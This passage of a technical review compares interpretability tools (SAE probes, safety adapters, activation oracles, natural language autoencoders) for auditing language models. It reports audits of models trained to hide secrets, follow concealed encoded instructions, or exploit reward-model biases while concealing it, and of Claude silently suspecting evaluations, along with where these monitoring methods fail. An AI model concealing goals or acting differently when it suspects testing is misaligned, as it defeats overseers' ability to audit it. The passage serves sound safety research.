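Rahman attributes the gap to the reconstruction objective, which rewards an SAE for preserving the directions along which activations vary most. A direction can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones even if activations vary little along it. One component of the safety-related activity accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstructions but 58% of the variance in what they left out. Deshpande described this kind of selective damage.

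Information loss alone doesn't fully explain the Llama-3.1-8B AUROC of 0.477, which is slightly below the roughly 0.5 expected if all the relevant information were lost. Other groups have built useful SAE probes for the same model, so the problem may lie in this particular SAE or in how the probe used it.

A probe given both the SAE features and the raw activation recovered 88–106% of the raw probe's performance. This is weak evidence that the features help, because they are computed from the activation and add no information to it, and a probe could match the raw one by giving them all zero weight. The 88% result suggests that thousands of extra inputs made the probe harder to fit. The gain at 106% is small and could come from the features making something already in the activation easier to access.

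Rahman's recommended system uses a raw probe and an SAE separately. The probe decides whether to flag a prompt, and the SAE then lists the features most active on it. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out datasets, and 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related feature among the top ten. The 98% is hard to interpret without the same figure for harmless prompts. The listed features describe the prompt but may not show why the probe flagged it, since the probe's direction can differ from all of theirs.

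### Retraining the dictionary

If reconstruction discards what a probe needs, researchers can change the objective. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, take an existing SAE and train it further on labelled texts with the loss

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₀ + β · BCE(sigmoid(v·z + c), y)

with the squared error averaged over the activation's entries. The second term stands for the limit on active features, which the SAE enforces through a threshold or by keeping only the top k. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier. It trains the probe and also changes the features, so that they become more useful for detecting the property y.

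The table gives AUROC on test texts from the same sources as the training texts.

| Task, model and layer | SAE probe before retraining | After retraining | Raw linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.813 | 0.867 | 0.806 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-2-2B, layer 16 | 0.809 | 0.847 | 0.803 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 17 | 0.830 | 0.916 | 0.913 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 0.790 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
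| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 17 | 0.712 | 0.879 | 0.888 |

Retraining closed most or all of the gap wherever the SAE had been behind. Malandri and colleagues call this the concept faithfulness gap, but it concerns only how well a sparse probe can decode the property, not whether the subject model uses it.

Malandri and colleagues describe the raw linear probe as an upper bound, yet the retrained SAE exceeds it in four of the five rows. It can do so because an SAE's encoder is not linear, so retraining it with labels amounts to training a small neural network. A neural network trained directly on the raw activations would be a fairer baseline for accuracy. Comparing the retrained SAE with one trained further on the same texts with β = 0 would isolate the effect of the labels. They trained and released these β = 0 versions but left the scores out of their summary of results.

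The method also loses the main advantage of starting from a dictionary, which was needing fewer labelled texts, because each version used 100,000 of them. It also changes the features, so their old descriptions may no longer fit. The reconstructions still explained 89–96% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary as a whole remained usable, but a small change to the features that matter for toxicity could alter what they respond to. A researcher would have to describe those features again before relying on them in an explanation.

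### Starting an adapter from safety features

The clearest published test of a dictionary as a starting point concerns LoRA adapters. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, wanted to train models to refuse harmful requests. The columns of B in an adapter's correction BA limit the directions in which the adapter can change the model's activations. Their method, SAILS, chooses these columns from the dictionary:

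1. Run the model on safe and unsafe responses, and select the features whose average strength differs most between them.
2. Collect the feature directions and use principal component analysis to compress them into about 16 directions that capture 80% of their variance.
3. Make these directions perpendicular and of equal length, scale them by 0.1, and use them as the starting columns of B.
4. Train the adapter as usual.

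The loss here is non-convex because the adapter multiplies two matrices and training changes both. Different starting points can therefore lead to different solutions even after long training, unlike for a logistic probe with a unique optimum.

Wang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about recovering the subspace S spanned by r safety-relevant directions. They measure the error of an estimate Ŝ by

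E = ‖P_Ŝ − P_S‖

where P is the matrix that projects onto a subspace, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Taking the difference between the average activations on safe and unsafe responses gives a single direction, and its error is exactly √(r − 1), no matter how much data there is. The error of the SAE method is at most

2√r ν / (σ₀ − √r ν)

where ν is the largest error in any of the relevant feature directions and σ₀ measures how distinct the true directions are.

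The theorem assumes that activations are sums of concept directions, that each concept has its own SAE feature with little cross-talk, and that only safety-relevant concepts differ on average between the two sets of responses. The last assumption is strong, since unsafe responses also tend to differ in topic, length and style. The comparison is also uneven because one direction cannot span a 16-dimensional space, so the error floor of √15, or about 3.9, would remain no matter how cleanly the activations separated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this floor applies only to the single-direction method and not to methods that extract several directions from raw activations.

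The upper bound is also useful only if the dictionary is very accurate. With r = 16 and σ₀ = 1, the best value for directions of length 1, an error of ν = 0.1 gives a bound of 1.3, well below the floor. With ν = 0.2, or feature directions about 11 degrees off, the bound is 8. Two subspaces of this size can differ by at most 5.7, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. This is a practical concern because Barin-Pacela and colleagues found wrong dictionary directions in artificial data.

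The experiments are stronger evidence. The table shows the share of responses to red-team prompts that a language-model judge rated safe, and how far the adapter's directions turned during training. O-LoRA is an adapter that starts from perpendicular directions taken from the model's weights.

| Model | LoRA, random start | O-LoRA | SAILS | Standard safety training | Angle from SAILS start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
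| Gemma-2-2B | 87.6% | 91.0% | 96.8% | 94.6% | 41° |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.4% | 89.0% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 54° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.0% | 90.8% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 44° |

"Standard safety training" means the developers' own instruction-tuned versions, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback. SAILS beat every other adapter on safety for all three models. Starting from task-related directions evidently helps, but no baseline starts from several directions extracted from the raw activations on the same safe and unsafe responses. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the SAE and how much from using examples of safe and unsafe behaviour before training.

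The safety rate also doesn't measure the quality of a refusal. In one example from the paper, the SAILS model's response to a request about drug smuggling is a question about the user's favourite superhero. SAILS models scored close to or above ordinary LoRA models on general ability tests, so the adapter didn't broadly damage them.

The starting labels become less reliable as the adapter's directions turn. After turning by 41 to 54 degrees, the directions no longer match the safety features that Wang and colleagues used to construct them. The researchers regard this movement as useful refinement but acknowledge that it limits the interpretability of the result. Adding a penalty for leaving the original subspace reduced the turn to 10 to 13 degrees, but it also lowered the safety rate on Gemma-2-2B from 96.8% to 95.2%.

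### The missing test of a started probe

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of a linear probe that starts at a feature direction and is then trained freely. Existing comparisons don't replace such a test. Tillman and Mossing, for instance, trained their raw probes to convergence with a penalty that pulled the weights towards zero, so a different starting point would not have changed the result. In the closest analogue, Barin-Pacela and colleagues started an older dictionary-learning method from an SAE's dictionary, which made training faster but led to the same optimum.

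The most promising setting for a test is one with very few positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this setting for spam and dishonest answers, using 1 to 10 positive examples. Adding many negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, compared with training on equal numbers of each. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain almost disappeared. Ordinary negative examples are easy to collect, and they also provide information that a few positive examples lack, by showing how activations vary when the property is absent. A probe that starts from dictionary directions would have to improve on this baseline to be worth using.

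The test would also have to count the labelled examples used to choose the feature. Suppose a researcher has five positive and five negative examples and looks for a feature that is stronger on all the positive ones. An irrelevant feature whose strengths are in random order has a 1 in 252 chance of passing. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, about 130 would pass by luck if all of them were active to varying degrees. Real features are mostly inactive, which lowers the number, but even 1,000 active ones would produce about four false candidates. Choosing a feature by its label instead requires no labelled examples, but those labels are often wrong.

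A fair experiment would therefore fix the total number of labelled examples and train the same probe from several starting points: zero, a feature chosen by its label, a feature chosen from the data, a random feature, and the difference between the average activations of the two classes. It would repeat this for different values of λ and record each trained probe's accuracy on unfamiliar texts and how well the original feature label still predicts the probe's scores.

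## Are answers more trustworthy through sparse concepts than through raw activations or written text?

Two other designs also turn activations into sentences. An activation oracle, which is a LatentQA decoder with broader training, reads raw activations with no bottleneck. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a written description, which serves as the bottleneck. An auditor could use either design or a PCD, so it matters which one gives the best reasons to believe an answer.

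All of these methods can fail in two ways that look like success. The model that writes the answer can invent something plausible. Asked about the user with brain fog, it might state that Llama represents her as a nurse, although nothing in the activations suggests this. The answering model can also recover the input text from the activations and reason from that, for instance by answering "female" because the system message mentions a woman. A reader can often catch an invented answer by checking the transcript, but text recovery is harder to catch because the answer agrees with the transcript.

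Anthropic describes a less obvious case of text recovery. A subject model's activations may represent several clues about a user without representing the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict users' backgrounds might infer this conclusion from the clues and wrongly attribute it to the subject model.

### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* kept the basic LatentQA design and widened the training to about a million examples. The training data included Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts and seven classification datasets rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. The decoder was also trained to read up to 20 consecutive activations and produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after them, a task that needs no labels. *Activation Oracles* added the activation being read to the decoder's own activation at a placeholder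 token, whereas Pan and colleagues replaced a word embedding with it. It used the same kind of norm matching as Meng and colleagues' verbalizer, so activations from any layer, or differences between activations, need no separate tuning.

They tested the oracles on four auditing tasks, in which someone has trained a secret or a bad habit into a model and an auditor must find it. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models. In Taboo, Gemma-2-9B gave hints for a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other versions of Gemma treated every user as one gender but denied knowing the user's gender, and the oracle beat the earlier interpretability methods there too. In the third task, Llama-3.3-70B followed hidden, encoded instructions. The oracle identified them 59% of the time,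 compared with 52% for the best interpretability baseline, but a method that only prompted the model did better than both.

The remaining task used models trained on risky advice about money, extreme sports or medicine. The oracle described the difference between the trained model's activations and the original's on a harmless prompt, and an auditing agent used that description to guess what the training was about. The average score was 2 out of 5, which means the agent identified the subject of the training. A specialised method scored about the same but needed tuning for each task.

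Taboo and the gender task are good evidence against text recovery, since the secret is nowhere in the prompt. The encoded instructions are weaker evidence, because an oracle that recovered the encoded text might be able to decode it. In PersonaQA, a test designed for this problem, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, gave them only the prompt "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food or sport. With the full training data, accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5 and about 14% for the open models, where an untrained decoder scored about 5%. The oracle had never seen these facts, so the extra correct answers must come from the activations.

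On PersonaQA, about 86% of the oracles' answers for the open models were wrong. The oracles aren't trained to express uncertainty, so they often answer even when their confidence is low, and a reader can't tell from a single answer whether it is correct.

When the activations contain enough text to work out an answer, a correct answer is much weaker evidence that an oracle is reporting what the model computed. In one experiment, an oracle for Qwen3-8B read activations from competition mathematics problems and wrote convincing solutions that reached the right result. It seemed to do so just as often when Qwen got the problem badly wrong, so it was apparently solving the problems instead of reporting Qwen's attempts.

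Bauer and colleagues wrote their better training questions with this failure in mind. A language model splits the subject model's written reasoning into two parts and asks about the second, while the oracle receives activations only from the first. The answer should be hard to guess from the first part's text but could plausibly be found in its activations. For Qwen3-8B, the oracle's performance peaked with activations from about 62% of the way through the layers, and reading five neighbouring layers together raised it further.

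Asking the same question several times and keeping only the cases where the answers mostly agree can reduce made-up answers. In a later Taboo test, requiring at least eight of ten answers to agree raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%. Only 19.4% of the cases met that requirement. This filter is less likely to help with text recovery, because an oracle that has recovered the text can give the same answer every time.

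### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs someone to ask the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question altogether. Their NLA starts from two copies of the subject model. One is the verbalizer, which receives a single activation a in place of a word embedding and writes a description t of under 500 tokens. The other is the reconstructor, which lacks the layers above the one that a came from. It reads only t and produces an estimate R(t) of the activation. Training minimises

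L = average of ‖a − R(t)‖²

The researchers measure progress as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

where ā is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through a choice of words. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

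This objective does not require the description to be readable or true, and some early runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of a passage. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of these summaries. Training on the summaries alone gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8.

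### What NLAs found in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to prompts entirely in English. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before any plausible hint in the prompt. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples in the data. An oracle's user would probably have needed to suspect this already to ask a question that pointed to it.

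In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer, and a separate method that traces how features influence the output supported this.

They also looked for signs that Claude suspected a test without saying so. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never voiced a suspicion. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. The percentages are useful only for comparing conditions, because flagging a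 transcript on any one of 50 tokens is an arbitrary rule.

The most direct comparison with a sparse dictionary comes from an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent with an NLA could find the root cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help the agent in any configuration, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them on the same kind of general data. The SAE features showed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

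This counts in favour of text, with some qualifications. The NLA began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already held some knowledge of the secret. At a later layer, NLAs never mentioned reward models. The agent also did not find significantly more of the individual habits with an NLA than without one.

### How often NLAs invent

Many specific claims in NLA descriptions are false. For instance, a description may correctly identify a passage as being about Korean history but name a source that the passage never mentions. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the input text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens, since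 recurring claims were more often true.

All these checks concern claims about the input text. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked against a transcript, and nobody knows whether the verbalizer invents such claims more or less often than claims about the text.

The evidence against text recovery is limited. Some descriptions quote the input. The researchers point out that a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a longer context in full, but one recovered sentence may be enough to support a guess about what the model believes. They also acknowledge that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on all five of their main tests of informativeness. The tests can therefore show that a description has become more informative without showing that its information goes beyond the text.

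### Does a good reconstruction show that a description is true?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is true. They divide a description into a part that identifies the activation and a part that characterises what it does. In their example, a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then claims that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case deleting the claim would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim would lower the score only if the new wording moved the reconstructed vector away from the activation. A false claim can therefore score well if its wording happens to put the vector in the right region.

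A result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this argument. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score measures closeness rather than truth, and that true claims do best because they are usually the closest. The trends are noisy, and none of the deleted claims was about the model's own reasoning.

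They apply the same argument to suspicions of being tested. Claude's activations might represent that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark, without representing a belief that Claude is being tested. Even then, the NLA measure would fall as prompts became more realistic. The experiments show that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but the name for that state comes from the verbalizer.

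Interventions can narrow this gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude that even numbers earned a reward, then asked for an odd one, and it usually gave an even number. They edited the NLA description so that "reward" became "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference

Δ = R(t_edited) − R(t)

to Claude's activation after rescaling it. Odd answers became much more common than with a random vector. In a similar experiment on a rhyming couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description changed the planned rhyme, but only about half the time.

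Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state is causally connected to the answer, but argue that it could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief. They propose using this kind of edit as a routine test for claims about what a state does, and marking untested claims as hypotheses. They write that independent checks are missing in the cases that matter most, such as hidden aims. Researchers can't look up a model's aims, but they can still change the state and see whether behaviour changes as the description predicts.

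### Tests on individual claims

Dingeto measured how much each claim matters to the reconstruction. He took a published NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, changed one claim at a time to a false alternative, and calculated

Δr(c) = r(t) − r(t with claim c changed)

where r is a similarity score between the original and reconstructed activation, set so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was a high 0.84. But with a threshold of 0.05, the reconstruction depended on only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected the score, while masking its content words destroyed it.

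The 2.1% is a lower bound. In a control where Dingeto knew the activation contained a particular topic, a related test detected that topic only 28% of the time. If the main test were equally insensitive, the true share would be about 7.5% (2.1% ÷ 0.28), which is still small. Probes were also about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. So the verbalizer often filled in details it had no access to, and the objective hardly penalised this.

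The starting summaries also affect accuracy. In another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers had Claude write deliberately false summaries for the warm start, then trained the NLA as usual. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal NLA, but only 0.7% of its claims were accurate, compared with 7.6%. The normal NLA's accuracy had itself fallen from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. This training removed irrelevant additions, such as a repeated remark about destroying Carthage, but not false statements that helped or did not hurt the reconstruction. The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may explain part of the high FVE. This was a small model with little training data, and its descriptions were much less accurate than those for Opus 4.6. Still, the experiment is clear evidence that NLAs with similar FVEs can differ greatly in accuracy.

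### Which objections apply to a list of concepts?

The objection about invention applies least to a PCD's concept list, which can't contain a concept that wasn't active. The encoder computes each concept's score with a dot product and an offset, so anyone with the weights can recompute whether a concept was in the top 16. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar point about SAEs and linear probes, which presumably have less capacity than a verbalizer to describe things that aren't there.

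However, the concept labels and the decoder's answer can still contain invented claims. The decoder produced the sentence "Llama refused because of legal liability", but the list of concepts shows only that a concept labelled with legal contexts was active. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often their decoder makes claims that the activations don't support.

The distinction between identifying and characterising applies to the labels too. Researchers test a label by whether it predicts where a feature is active, and Šekrst and Geld note that this test can't separate what a feature does from what accompanies it. One advantage of a label such as "legal contexts" is that it usually doesn't state a purpose, so a reader is less likely to mistake it for an account of why the model acted. The decoder's answer adds the purpose, and neither the list nor the label confirms it.

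Private codes are a greater worry for a PCD than for an NLA because they are harder to test for. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased an NLA's descriptions, shuffled the points or translated them into French, the FVE dropped only a little. A code hidden in the exact wording would not have survived those changes. Nobody can paraphrase a PCD's list of numbered directions. The closest tests are to round the strengths or give the labels to another reader, and Huang and colleagues report neither.

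The warm-start problem doesn't apply to a PCD, because its encoder starts from random directions and isn't given a language model's description of what an activation should mean. A language model writes only the labels, which the decoder never receives.

The concern about text recovery applies fully to PCDs. The concept lists can hold the input text many times over, and pretraining rewards the encoder for preserving it. The best evidence against text recovery in a PCD is the injected-concept test, where the decoder named many of the concepts even though the prompt was only "Hi." But the researchers had added the vectors for those concepts. Huang and colleagues have not tested a PCD on facts trained into a model's weights, as in PersonaQA, so the evidence against text recovery is stronger for the oracles.

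### What a check requires

The designs differ in what a person has to do to test an answer.

| | Activation oracle | PCD | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reader can check directly | Nothing except agreement with the transcript | Whether a concept with a relevant label was active | Whether claims about the input match the transcript |
| Testing whether the answer depends on a stated reason | No separate reason to test | Delete the concept and ask again | Edit the claim and reconstruct |
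| Testing whether the subject model uses it | Needs a separate intervention | Remove or add the concept's direction | Add the difference between two reconstructions |
| Can it express relations? | Yes, in the answer | Yes in the answer, no in the list | Yes, in the description |
| Does someone have to ask? | Yes | For an answer, but not for the list | No |

In principle, a PCD offers the easiest first check. Reading a label takes seconds, and deleting a concept requires only another run of the decoder. This saves less effort if the label is wrong or the concept list for a long message has thousands of entries. Nobody has reported whether people catch more wrong answers with the list than without it.

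NLAs take a lot of compute to use. They write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. Training an activation oracle for the larger Llama-3.3-70B took only 90 processor-hours in total, on the newer H200 processors. Oracles also take more compute to run than SAEs or probes, but they only need to run when the user asks a question.

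Text can express relations that an unordered list of concepts can't, such as an NLA's statement that the patient blames the doctor. A PCD's decoder can write the same sentence, but a reader can't use the list to check who blames whom. It is unclear how often an NLA gets such a relation right. Its specific claims fail most often, and relations are usually specific. An NLA that swapped the doctor and the patient might still reconstruct the activation fairly well.

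A question can lead a verbalizer to invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLA verbalizers to answer questions and found that simple rewording shifted the verbalizers' scores by up to ten percentage points. One verbalizer, asked about a request for help bypassing electronic locks, invented a rationale about memorable brand names. The researchers argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence, because no question suggests an answer. A PCD's encoder has part of this advantage, since it produces its list of concepts without the question. Someone who reads the list before asking anything can look for surprises in it, as they would in an NLA description.

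Another way to check answers is with a separate probe, which could work equally well for an NLA, a PCD or an oracle. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a very small language model, with extra linear classifiers so that chosen words stayed easy to read from its activations. A newly trained probe then separated true from false claims in the NLA's descriptions with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without this training. For 64 chosen words, any loss in the model's language prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. He then replaced true words with false ones, choosing the edits that kept the reconstruction score highest. These edits removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false claim, but the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.952. The check works only for content that someone chose in advance, and the subject model needs the extra training.

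### A comparison of all three

The main experiments compare the designs in pairs. Huang and colleagues tested a PCD against LatentQA on Llama-3.1-8B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs against SAEs in the auditing game, and question-answering decoders that started from an NLA against ones that started from simpler training. None of these experiments, nor any in *Activation Oracles*, compares a PCD, an activation oracle and an NLA on the same model and tasks. The results can't be compared directly across papers, because the models range from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and the tasks hardly overlap.

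A fair comparison would train all three on activations from one layer of one open model, with the same text and a similar amount of computation. The oracle would need the improvements that Bauer and colleagues found, because any bottleneck would look good compared with a weak oracle. A fourth system, an ordinary language model that reads only the transcript, would show how many questions can be answered from the text alone.

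The tasks should separate the two failures. Researchers could test for text recovery with facts trained into the weights, as in PersonaQA, and with conversations in which the model demonstrably assumes something different from what the text suggests. They could test for invention by asking the same questions about models without the secret, where the correct answer is that there is no secret. NLAs don't take questions, so a separate reader would have to answer from their descriptions. The same reader should also be given the PCD's labels.

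The comparison should also test how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Each participant would see an answer with whatever evidence its design provides and decide within a fixed time whether to trust it. Half the answers would be wrong. A PCD could be less accurate than an oracle and still be the better tool if its concept list lets people reject more of the wrong answers without also rejecting the right ones.
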